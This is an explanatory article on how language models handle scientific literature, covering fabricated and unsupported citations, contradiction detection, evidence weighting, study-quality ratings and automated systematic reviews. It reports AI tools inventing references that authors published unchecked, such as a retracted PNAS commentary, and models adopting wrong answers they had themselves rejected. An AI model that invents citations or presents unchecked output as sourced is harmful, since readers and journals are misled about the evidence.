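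Published papers are harder to screen because nearly all their references are real. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, 27 of every 10,000 references are fabricated. A checker that caught all 27 but wrongly flagged 1% of the real references would raise about 100 false flags, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. People therefore need to check what screening tools flag. In *Nature*'s analysis, 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications had references that pointed to genuine works, and reporters couldn't settle another 13. For the machine learning conference ICLR, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and passed 9,000 to people to check.

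Checking whether a real paper supports a claim requires finding the relevant passage, which may be in a table or an appendix, and comparing its population, dose and strength of evidence with those in the claim. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which uses a paper's full text to label a claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, but adds that no method is foolproof. Zhao and colleagues believe that unsupported citations are more common than invented ones, and that reliable ways to detect them are still being developed. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

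### Penalties

Institutions have so far acted mainly against invented references, which are easier to prove. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions show clear signs that nobody checked a model's output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as hallucinated references, according to arXiv's scientific director (CERN Courier, 2026). 404 Media reports that after the ban, these authors must have a paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before the rule, 78.8% of nonexistent citations in submissions got past arXiv's moderators.

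Opinions differ on how severely journals should treat fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references, and that she bars their authors from resubmitting. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references, and correct the rest.

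When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Some have acted since. In November, Taylor & Francis withdrew an editorial by the editors of one of its journals, who couldn't explain its fake references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

### Correct citations and correct conclusions

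In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) explain in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Investigators couldn't find most of the dozen or so references in public databases. The commentary also included an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules. But if the PubMed numbers were right, the argument rested on real papers, and its conclusions may have been sound even though the reference list was unreliable.

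An answer can also be wrong when its citations are faithful. In the drug example, an answer based only on the drug study and the marker study would get full marks for its citations but be wrong for a 70-year-old. Faithful citations show that a system retrieved its statements accurately, which it can do without integrating anything.

Citation checks may even penalize integration. A checker that compares each sentence with one cited paper at a time will mark a correct conclusion as unsupported if no single paper states it. A system tuned to pass such checks will do best by keeping to sentences that a single paper already contains. A fair checker would have to decide whether the drug, marker and age studies jointly imply the answer, which requires integrating them.

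## Noticing and weighing papers that disagree

When two papers disagree, a system has to notice the disagreement, check that it is real and decide how far to trust each side.

### When two findings conflict

In the earlier example, the drug study and the age study seem to disagree, but both are right if everyone in the drug study was younger than 60. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) points out that findings clash only when the researchers measured comparable things. If the doses, tissues, timing or methods of measurement differed, both findings may be right.

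When papers seem to disagree, the cause is often a difference between the studies that the conflicting sentences don't mention. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the antibiotic colistin. Laboratories use a fixed concentration, 2 mg per litre, to classify strains of a bacterium as susceptible or resistant. One claim is that this threshold works in Greek intensive care units, and another is that it misclassifies 30% of resistant strains in a Thai survey. A program that compared only these two claims would report a contradiction, but they differ because the countries have different strains and the laboratories used the test differently. The paper lists twelve such sources of difference, including population, study design and outcome definition, and adds a thirteenth category for unknown causes.

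The number of possible conflicts is also a problem. A field of 5,000 papers has about 12.5 million pairs, so a checker that compared every pair and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 12,500 false alarms. Hossain and colleagues extracted an average of 2.6 claims from each abstract. At that rate, the field's abstracts alone would contain about 13,000 claims, or 85 million pairs of claims.

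Systems therefore filter the pairs before judging any. *CLASH* (2026) describes a two-stage method for finding contradictions in collections of policy documents. Hossain and colleagues started with 202,180 biomedical abstracts and kept 50,000 pairs of claims that were close in meaning and showed signs of disagreement, such as a negation in one claim. A small language model then labelled part of this pool, and found only seven direct contradictions in one test set of 2,500 pairs.

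Seven may be too few, because another small model that relabelled 1,000 pairs labelled direct contradictions much more often. It agreed with the original labels 64% of the time. But it was given only the claims, not the abstracts, so it may have mistaken differences in context for contradictions. No expert has determined which model's labels are more accurate.

### Knowing where to look

Models can often recognise a contradiction when someone shows it to them, but they seldom find one in a complete paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test of four 2025 models on 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer. The models read each paper and answered a long questionnaire that included a question about contradictions. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions inside these papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5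 Flash each found one of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano found none.

The researchers then gave the models only the passages, figures and tables that contained the contradictions. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical limits.

The score of one in 13 understates what the models found, since GPT-5 also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human had missed. But GPT-5 also reported two contradictions that weren't there, and GPT-5 Nano reported four that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the numbers in a subgroup didn't add up, though its own answer showed that they did.

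The researchers attribute the poor results on full papers to context rot. That is probably not the whole explanation, because one paper fills only a small part of these models' context windows, and isolating a passage also shows the model where to look. A study of figures separates these two effects, because its models always received the whole paper.

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31 manuscripts in which a peer reviewer had found a figure or table that contradicted the text. In one, the caption says the third of three setups takes written input, but the diagram shows it taking a photograph. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote ordinary reviews and were given no hint that the manuscripts contained errors. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The reviews mentioned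 the nearest correct figure almost as often as the flawed one.

In a separate run, the unprompted models identified the contradiction in 4.3% of reviews. The share rose to 20.4% when the prompt named the figure, with no hint that anything was wrong with it. A general instruction to check for contradictions did not help. When a model chose three figures to check, the share was 4.8%, and the three included the flawed figure only about a third of the time.

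The true rates are probably lower than reported. Two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, judged whether a review had identified the contradiction, and GPT-5.4 had also written some of the reviews. When two of the researchers checked 19 reviews that these judges had accepted, they agreed that only 10 had identified the contradiction. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the percentages, provided the judges were equally lenient in each.

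Both studies concern contradictions inside a single paper. To find contradictions between papers, a system must also choose which papers to compare, and the conflicting findings may use different terms and units.

### A constraint problem hidden in laboratory reports

In an experiment by Zeevi and colleagues, the models were given all the evidence but had to work out which findings belonged together. In a small example, three laboratories, A, B and C, have repeated some of one another's experiments under identical conditions. A copying accident may have reversed every result in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. If A and B report the same direction for an experiment they share, the accident reversed either both sets of records or neither. If 1 stands for reversed records and 0 for intact ones, then A = B.

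Suppose that B and C also agree on an experiment, so B = C, but A and C disagree on another, so A ≠ C. Together with A = B, these constraints can't all hold. The best answer satisfies as many of the three as possible, and here six of the eight possible answers tie by satisfying two.

Each of the 48 cases in the real test had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 came from shared experiments and two came from laboratories whose status was given in the prompt. Zeevi and colleagues built each case so that one answer satisfied 23 constraints, the second-best answer satisfied 22, and none of the other 4,094 possible answers satisfied more than 21.

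They then wrote up the shared experiments as 44 short reports, two per experiment, worded differently and without saying which reports matched. In one report, a molecule resembling viral RNA lowered the activity of an immune gene. A biologist would expect it to raise the activity, so this result is a hint that the laboratory's records are reversed. Such hints favoured the runner-up in one version of the reports. In the other version, the researchers removed that bias by reversing both reports of selected experiments, which left every agreement and disagreement between laboratories unchanged.

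The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model found the best-supported answer.

| Model | Constraints stated plainly | Reports, hints favour runner-up | Reports, no such hints | Hints, told to formalise | Hints, told to formalise and that experiments are paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 65 | 77 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 | 27 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
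| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 13 | 31 | 31 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 27 | 79 | 44 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 31 | 79 | 56 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 0 | 69 | 8 | 63 |

Every model did best when the constraints were stated plainly, so solving the logical problem was not the main difficulty. Opus 5 chose the runner-up in 71% of cases with the hints and 2% without them. Neither removing the hints nor mentioning the pairing changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by more than chance could explain.

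The last two columns differ only in whether the models were told, in a single sentence, that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. Adding that sentence raised Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, even though it didn't identify which reports matched. Opus 5 could evidently match the reports and solve the resulting problem, but often didn't without being told that matches existed.

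Whether Opus 5 was wrong to follow the biology is debatable. A laboratory that reports many well-known effects backwards probably has reversed records, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science. But the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent result, and the runner-up requires two. One neutral sentence also changed most of Opus 5's answers, which suggests that it had not deliberately weighed the biology against the constraints.

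GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, helped write the synthetic reports and proposed the expected direction of each effect. Real papers rarely agree or disagree so cleanly, and they rarely include a sentence telling the reader which experiments are paired. A reviewer who wanted to add one would first have to find the pairs. The hints mattered because they made the better-supported answer look surprising, and readers can't supply a surprising conclusion themselves.

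### Stored beliefs and supplied text

The models' expectations about biology in that experiment presumably came from their weights. Researchers call this kind of clash a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three types. The supplied text can contradict what the model learned in training, passages in the text can contradict each other, or the weights can hold inconsistent versions of a fact, so that the model's answer changes with the wording of the question. A disputed scientific topic can easily produce all three at once.

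Early experiments differed widely on whether models follow the supplied text or their stored answer when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the text 96% of the time. The 2021 study only swapped one name for another in a passage, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the opposing answer. The amount of text matters too. In a 2022 experiment that supplied 50 to 100 passages, models fell back on stored answers less than 3.6% of the time.

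Plausible passages can still mislead newer models. In one test cited in the same paper, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions that drew on its stored knowledge, but 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

In *HealthContradict* (2025), Zhang, Bornet and colleagues tested language models on medical questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They paired each question with one document that gave the correct answer and one that gave the wrong answer. The documents averaged 2,347 words. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions answered correctly by two older OpenAI models and Meditron3-8B, a small model tuned for medicine.

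| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Correct one only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| Wrong one only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 60.8 |
| Correct, then wrong | 94.5 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| Wrong, then correct | 81.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

A wrong document lowered every model's score, even though the models could answer most questions without documents. Part of the drop came from following the prompt, which told them to answer from the supplied documents. The scores without documents are less impressive than they look, since the right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases. When given both a correct and a wrong document, GPT-4o scored 13 points higher if the correct one came first.

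*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that are disputed or change over time. Whether a fact was disputed or changeable predicted this resistance better than how well known it was. If this holds for current models, new papers would have the least influence on answers about live controversies, where readers most need them.

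### A law for how models weigh evidence

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed an equation for what happens when a model that already leans towards an answer receives a message that proposes one:

p(y|e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

- y is a possible answer and e is the evidence, such as a calculator's result or a retrieved statement.
- q(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer before it sees the evidence.
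- 1+a is the prior weight, which sets how much of that earlier opinion survives. At 1 it survives in full, and at 0 the model forgets it.
- φ(y) is the tilt, the push that the evidence gives to the answer it proposes. It is zero for every other answer.
- p(y|e) is the probability after the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide the results by their total to make them add up to one.

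A reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, has a prior weight of 1. The tilt then depends only on how reliable the source is and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A prior weight below 1 means the reader partly discards its earlier belief whenever new evidence arrives.

Suppose that before reading the age study, a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the drug still raises the marker after age 60, and 0.2 that it doesn't. The age study gives a tilt of 1 to "doesn't", which multiplies that answer's weight by exp(1), or about 2.72.

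| Reader | "Still raises it" | "Doesn't" | Final probability of "doesn't" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, prior weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 | 0.54 / 1.34 = 0.40 |
| Prior weight 0.4 | 0.8^0.4 = 0.91 | 0.2^0.4 × 2.72 = 1.43 | 1.43 / 2.34 = 0.61 |

The same paper leaves the Bayesian reader doubtful but changes the other reader's mind. Much of this difference is unrelated to the paper's contents, because raising 0.8 and 0.2 to the power 0.4 already lifts the probability of "doesn't" from 0.20 to 0.36 before the tilt is applied. The change of mind happens to be right here, but a badly run study with the same tilt would move the reader just as far.

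The law also predicts that the order of papers matters. Suppose a second, equally persuasive paper supports "still raises it". For the Bayesian reader, the two papers cancel in either order, and the probability of "doesn't" returns to 0.20. The reader with a prior weight of 0.4 ends at 0.31 if the age study comes first and at 0.59 if it comes last, because each new paper also shrinks the effect of earlier ones. After three papers, the original opinion counts for 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6% of its original weight.

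### What the measurements found

Kawada and Kellis tested the law in more than ten million trials on twelve open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Most of the detailed measurements used arithmetic. For example, a model might have to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a message with a calculator's answer of 137. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each number before and after the message. In the nine models that took the full arithmetic test, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave their initial probabilities less than full weight.

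The weight on the model's own knowledge also depended on where the number came from. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user suggested the number and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool returned it. A research agent usually gets papers from a search tool, so it may discount its own knowledge more than a model whose user pastes in the same text.

A model was more likely to accept an error it was already inclined to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong numbers only 6% of the time. A model has probably already learned in training a mistake that several papers repeat, so it may be particularly ready to accept that mistake when it reads those papers.

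When models received two messages in turn, they gave the later one more weight, as the law predicts, though most discounted the first less than predicted. If the second message repeated the first, the models largely ignored it. That is sensible for exact copies, but it doesn't show that a model would recognise when two differently worded papers cover the same group of patients.

In *HealthContradict*, by contrast, GPT-4o seemed to give more weight to the first document. The two studies used different models and very different texts, so the direction of the effect may depend on the setting.

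### Adopting answers they had rejected

Kawada and Kellis also asked whether a model's judgement of an answer affects its use of that answer. They used logic puzzles in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the conditions.

When they could write out the check, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the proposed solutions that broke a condition, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the same models had to solve the puzzles with those solutions offered as suggestions, and they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3 32B, which had rejected every bad solution, adopted them all.

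The written check contained only bad solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Another test included good solutions and asked about the conditions one at a time. Eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100% on it, where guessing would give 50%, so most of them could do at least some real checking. But they may have copied the suggestion because they had no better answer. Ministral 3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

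Results were similar for problems in physics and molecular biology. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of the 18. Rejection made a measurable difference on one task, matching a DNA strand to its complement, which needs only a simple letter-by-letter check.

Longer reasoning helped the one model that used it, Gemma 4 31B, which adopted 45% of wrong answers when its reasoning was short and 21% when it was long. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens they were allowed.

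The researchers could also detect, from the internal states of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, whether a proposed number had the right last digit. Strengthening that signal raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed answers from 37% to 53% but barely affected Llama's, so Llama stored the result of the check without using it.

### How closely these tasks resemble reading papers

The messages in Kawada and Kellis's tests mostly assert an answer without giving reasons, while a paper comes with methods, data and an argument that the model can examine. Their tasks have exact answers, which most open scientific questions lack. The models they tested are smaller than the best commercial ones and did little reasoning, while current research agents reason at length. Kawada and Kellis acknowledge that nobody has measured how common the problem is in deployed scientific systems. They estimated the prior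 weight from the probabilities a model gives to each answer, and commercial providers often don't reveal those in full.

The law is most useful as a warning that a model's criticism of a paper may not affect the model's conclusion. The model can write that a trial was small and badly controlled, then give it full weight in the summary. A reader can test for this by removing the trial and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

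### Weighing published results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) came closer to real research by using published results. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells or a similar drug in the same cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers withhold the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly. Other questions concern genes that cancer cells need to survive and genetic variants linked to human traits.

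This task comes close to integration, because the answer isn't in any single result. A model could still recall some answers from training, since the data are public.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But when Igoe and colleagues measured the models' stated probabilities with the Brier score, neither model did significantly better than always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

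This is partly due to the test's design. Igoe and colleagues made exactly half of the hypotheses true, and the models' probabilities were too low on average. Outside such a test, most pairings of a drug with a gene probably show no strong effect, so a low starting estimate is reasonable. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

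Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and found that every model also changed its odds too much on average. The worst was Qwen3 30B, an open model, answering without reasoning. Its changes, measured on a logarithmic scale, were about eight times as large as the results justified. A prior weight below 1 or too large a tilt could produce such excessive changes.

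The models also misjudged how relevant some evidence was. On the drug experiments, all of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of activity across the whole genome than to specific measurements, even though experts had ranked the specific measurements as more relevant.

Training can improve this kind of judgement. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 to minimise errors in their stated probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. Another version reacted to each result by almost the right amount. A model trained on two of the three areas of biology and tested on the third still gave probabilities of about the right size, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Weighing evidence in a new field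 seems to require knowledge of that field.

The results are short structured records with an effect size and a measure of statistical confidence. A model that reads papers must first extract these values from the text and notice whether the study was badly run.

### Judging the quality of each study

Models vary in how strictly they judge studies. In the test on papers about the breast cancer virus, experts and models scored each paper against ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. GPT-5's scores were close to the experts'. One paper only compared public data on mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which can't show causation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. A synthesis built on those scores would treat a loose correlation as strong evidence.

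*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) assesses quality on a larger scale. Its system scored 4,347 papers, most of them reports of randomised trials, on eight aspects of quality, including statistical power, selective reporting and conflicts of interest. Where possible, it also reads the trial's registration and protocol to compare what the researchers planned with what they reported. Each judgement links to the passage that supports it, so a reader can check it without rereading the whole paper.

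A quality score may still not affect the conclusion if a language model has to weigh it while writing. Ordinary code can apply the scores instead, for example by excluding trials that score below a set threshold before pooling the rest. The result then changes whenever a score crosses the threshold, regardless of what the model would otherwise have concluded.

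## Automating the stages of a systematic review

In a systematic review, reviewers decide paper by paper which studies belong and what each one found, then combine the numbers with a statistical formula. Most of the work of integration therefore consists of many small tasks that a machine could do separately. The time and money involved are a strong incentive to automate them. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 195 reviews that took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, and an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs per review.

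| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The question and the rules for which studies count | Hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts |
| Screening | Titles and abstracts | Articles worth reading in full |
| Full-text check | Complete articles | The list of included studies |
| Data extraction | Included studies | A table of group sizes, effects and errors |
| Bias assessment | Included studies | A rating of how far to trust each one |
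| Pooling | The table and the ratings | One estimate and its margin of error |

### Search, screening and the full-text check

The rules for including a study in a review usually specify a population, a treatment or exposure, a comparison and an outcome. A trial of the right drug in the wrong patients matches the topic but fails these rules, so a search that ranks papers by topic finds many that reviewers must reject.

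In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from 422 meta-analyses in the *Nature* family of journals and ran systems on 86 of them. The systems searched 140,585 PubMed records for the articles the original reviewers included. An ordinary keyword search found 65% of these articles in its top 100 results, and a search engine trained on other meta-analyses found 84%. The trained engine found 92% in its top 200, but about 183 of those 200 records were not in the original review. Searching all of PubMed, which lists tens of millions of records, would be harder.

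Cruz and colleagues report that another system, TrialMind, found 71% to 83% of the studies in 100 published reviews, compared with 14% to 23% for searches written by people. The lower range can't fairly represent professional searchers, since the reviewers who wrote those reviews had found every study in them.

Developers have had most success with screening. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues tested their system, otto-SR, on 32,357 records from five reviews. They measured sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity, the share of irrelevant records that a screener correctly rejects. They counted a record as relevant if the review had included the study in its final list.

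| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Pairs of graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |

The human reviewers missed nearly one eligible study in five, so they are a less demanding benchmark than they might seem. Because most records are irrelevant, even a very high specificity lets many of them through. In a set of 146,276 records, the number otto-SR later screened for 12 Cochrane reviews, a specificity of 97.9% would let through about 3,000 irrelevant ones, or 250 per review.

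Cruz and colleagues cite a comparison of 18 language models on three reviews, in which the models saved one reviewer between 33% and 93% of the screening work, depending strongly on how reviewers worded the rules.

Fewer tests cover the full-text check. *AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review of the Economic Burden of Pneumococcal Disease* (2026) describes a system that the drug company Merck and a partner built on GPT-4. The system kept 22 of 23 relevant articles when it screened abstracts and 17 of 19 when it read full texts. With so few articles, the true recall at the full-text stage could be from 69% to 97%. A system also has to obtain the full text, and only 57% of the records in Xie and colleagues' collection have a free one in PubMed Central.

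### Extracting the numbers

To extract data, a reviewer records the number of people in each group of a trial, the average outcome, its spread and whatever else the meta-analysis formula needs. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini the full text of 58 trials from six published meta-analyses on blood pressure, diabetes and bone disorders. For statistical results, precision was between 0.81 and 0.95, but recall ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. All three models are well behind current ones.

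Missing values made up 88% of the errors and wrong values another 10%. In one case a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. An omission does less damage if somebody notices it, because a blank cell shows where to look, whereas nothing marks a wrong group size as an error.

Asking a model to check its own work raised recall by only about two points on average. Prompts written for each medical field, which listed the outcomes to look for, helped much more, raising Gemini's recall for statistical results from 0.45 to 0.76. Similarly, models found contradictions within single papers far more easily when the prompt directed them to the right place.

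Cao and colleagues got better results from otto-SR, which extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, against 79.7% for human researchers. The two tests use different measures and different papers, so the gap between them doesn't show how much extraction has improved. Accuracy also depends on the format of the data. The Merck system initially converted tables to text, which garbled those with several rows of headings. When its developers gave GPT-4o images of the tables instead, it scored an F1 of 95% on costs in tables, compared with 80% on costs described in the main text.

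### Rating the risk of bias

To assess bias, a reviewer answers a fixed set of questions and rates whether a study's design could have distorted its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Cao and colleagues report that otto-SR's ratings agreed closely with those of experts on 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the scores were 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

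High agreement can hide important errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 trials have a high risk of bias, and a system rates five of these as low risk and gets everything else right. It agrees with the experts on 95 trials and would score 0.94 on the measure that Cao and colleagues used, but it has missed half of the high-risk trials, which a reviewer most needs to know about.

Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models correctly answered 84.5% to 89.5% of the individual questions about 30 trials. If errors are independent, a model that answers each question correctly 87% of the time will complete a five-question checklist without a mistake for only about half of the trials.

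### Pooling three trials

The final stage is arithmetic. Suppose three trials measure how far the drug from the earlier example raises the marker, in standard deviations. Each trial also reports a standard error, which shows how far its estimate is likely to be off by chance. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, gives precise trials more influence:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

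| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight | Weight × effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 | 10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | −5 |
| Total | | | 225 | 25 |

The pooled effect is 25/225, or 0.11. Its standard error, one divided by the square root of the total weight, is 1/15, or 0.067. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.02 to 0.24. Because the interval includes zero, reviewers would conclude that the trials do not show an effect.

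If the search misses trial C, the pooled effect becomes 30/125, or 0.24, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.42. The review would then report that the drug works, even though all its numbers and citations would be correct.

This calculation assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect. A random-effects analysis drops that assumption and lets the true effect vary from trial to trial. It takes three steps:

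1. Measure the disagreement. Multiply each trial's weight by the square of its distance from the pooled effect, and add up the results. Here the total is 5.47. With three trials, chance alone would produce about 2.
2. Turn the excess into a variance between trials. The excess of 3.47, divided by a scaling factor that depends on the weights (133 here), is 0.026.
3. Add that variance to each trial's own squared standard error and recompute the weights. They fall to 15, 28 and 28.

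The pooled effect is now 0.14, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.38. The small trial A counts for more than before, and the interval is wider because the trials disagree. I², the share of the total disagreement beyond what chance would predict, is 63%. Without trial C, the two remaining trials agree about as well as chance would predict. The random-effects result is then 0.24 again, so missing one trial still changes the conclusion.

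By the definition used here, the pooled effect counts as integration because it depends on all three trials and appears in none of them. But ordinary code combines the results. The language model supplies the list of trials and the numbers in the table, each of which comes from a single paper. A model that makes no mistakes about single papers could therefore produce a correct pooled estimate without combining anything itself.

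Someone still has to decide whether the trials are similar enough to pool. If trial C enrolled only people over 60, the marker's response may depend on age, in which case neither 0.11 nor 0.14 describes either age group. A good reviewer would report the groups separately. Random-effects pooling will treat the difference as unexplained variation unless someone checks for an effect of age.

### How losses multiply

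A study dropped at one stage of a review can't return at a later one, so losses add up even when each stage keeps a high share of the studies that reach it.

| Stage | Share kept | Studies left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 0.90 | 90 |
| Screening | 0.80 | 72 |
| Full-text check | 0.95 | 68 |
| Data extraction | 0.93 | 64 |

Each stage looks acceptable on its own, but together they lose more than a third of the evidence. If the losses are unrelated to the results and the studies are about the same size, the estimate will still be right on average, with a confidence interval about 25% wider. The damage is much greater if the missing studies differ from the rest. A trial that found no effect may be easy to lose at every stage because it appears in an obscure journal, mentions the outcome only in a table, or leaves it out of the abstract.

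Multiplying published recalls gives only a rough forecast, because most tests measure each stage on a complete set of studies rather than on what the previous stage let through. Studies that are hard to find may also be hard to screen, in which case the losses overlap and overall recall is higher than the product. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage system and calculates that 95% accuracy per stage would leave 60% at the end. Lin and Yeh think this overstates the problem, partly because people check the work at five points and the statistical stages run on ordinary code. The system would cost an estimated $15 to $30 in model fees for a small review, but they have not yet tested whether its results are right.

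### Where MetaSyn's systems lost the evidence

Xie and colleagues measured the losses by following each reference article from the search to the final report. They tested three systems, all of which used GPT-5.4 and the trained search engine. In the simplest, GPT-5.4 read 200 titles and abstracts at once, along with the eligibility rules, and wrote the report in one step. ProtoMA screened each article before writing. The third system was GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep research agent.

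| System | Found by the search | Named in the report | Share of named articles that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in one step | 92% | 48% | 77% |
| ProtoMA | 79% | 39% | 63% |
| GPT-Researcher | 72% | 30% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 in one step, given only the right articles | 100% | 48% | 91% |

In the last row, the researchers removed every wrong article from the input, and GPT-5.4 still named fewer than half of the right ones. The length of the input can't explain this, since it was about 20 abstracts instead of 200. Taking the first 12 articles from a list with the right ones at the top would have found 74% of them.

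After its search, ProtoMA lost reference articles only at screening. It accepted only 49% of those the search had found, and every article it accepted reached the report. The model was evidently too strict, or the abstracts contained too little information for it to confirm that a study met the rules. Some decisions need the full text, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the one-step system the original reviewers' rules hardly changed its selections, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying the rules to each article.

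otto-SR's 96.7% sensitivity is hard to square with these figures. Its developers built and tuned it for screening, whereas the MetaSyn systems are fairly simple pipelines, so the gap may reflect engineering more than what the models can do. The final lists also differed from one system to another. The twelve main setups that Xie and colleagues tried, taken together, named 76% of the reference articles, while the best single one named 51%. Running several systems and merging their lists would therefore recover many of the lost studies, though it would also bring in more wrong ones.

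Finding more of the right papers didn't make the conclusions better. The systems had to say whether the answer to the review's question was positive, negative or mixed, and their answers matched the original review's 51% to 62% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched it more often with a plain keyword search (59%) than with the trained search engine (51%).

### otto-SR and its critics

In their most ambitious test, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer, since the task included updating the reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These are real cases of the effect shown in the three-trial example, and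 they are the best evidence that automated screening can change medical conclusions.

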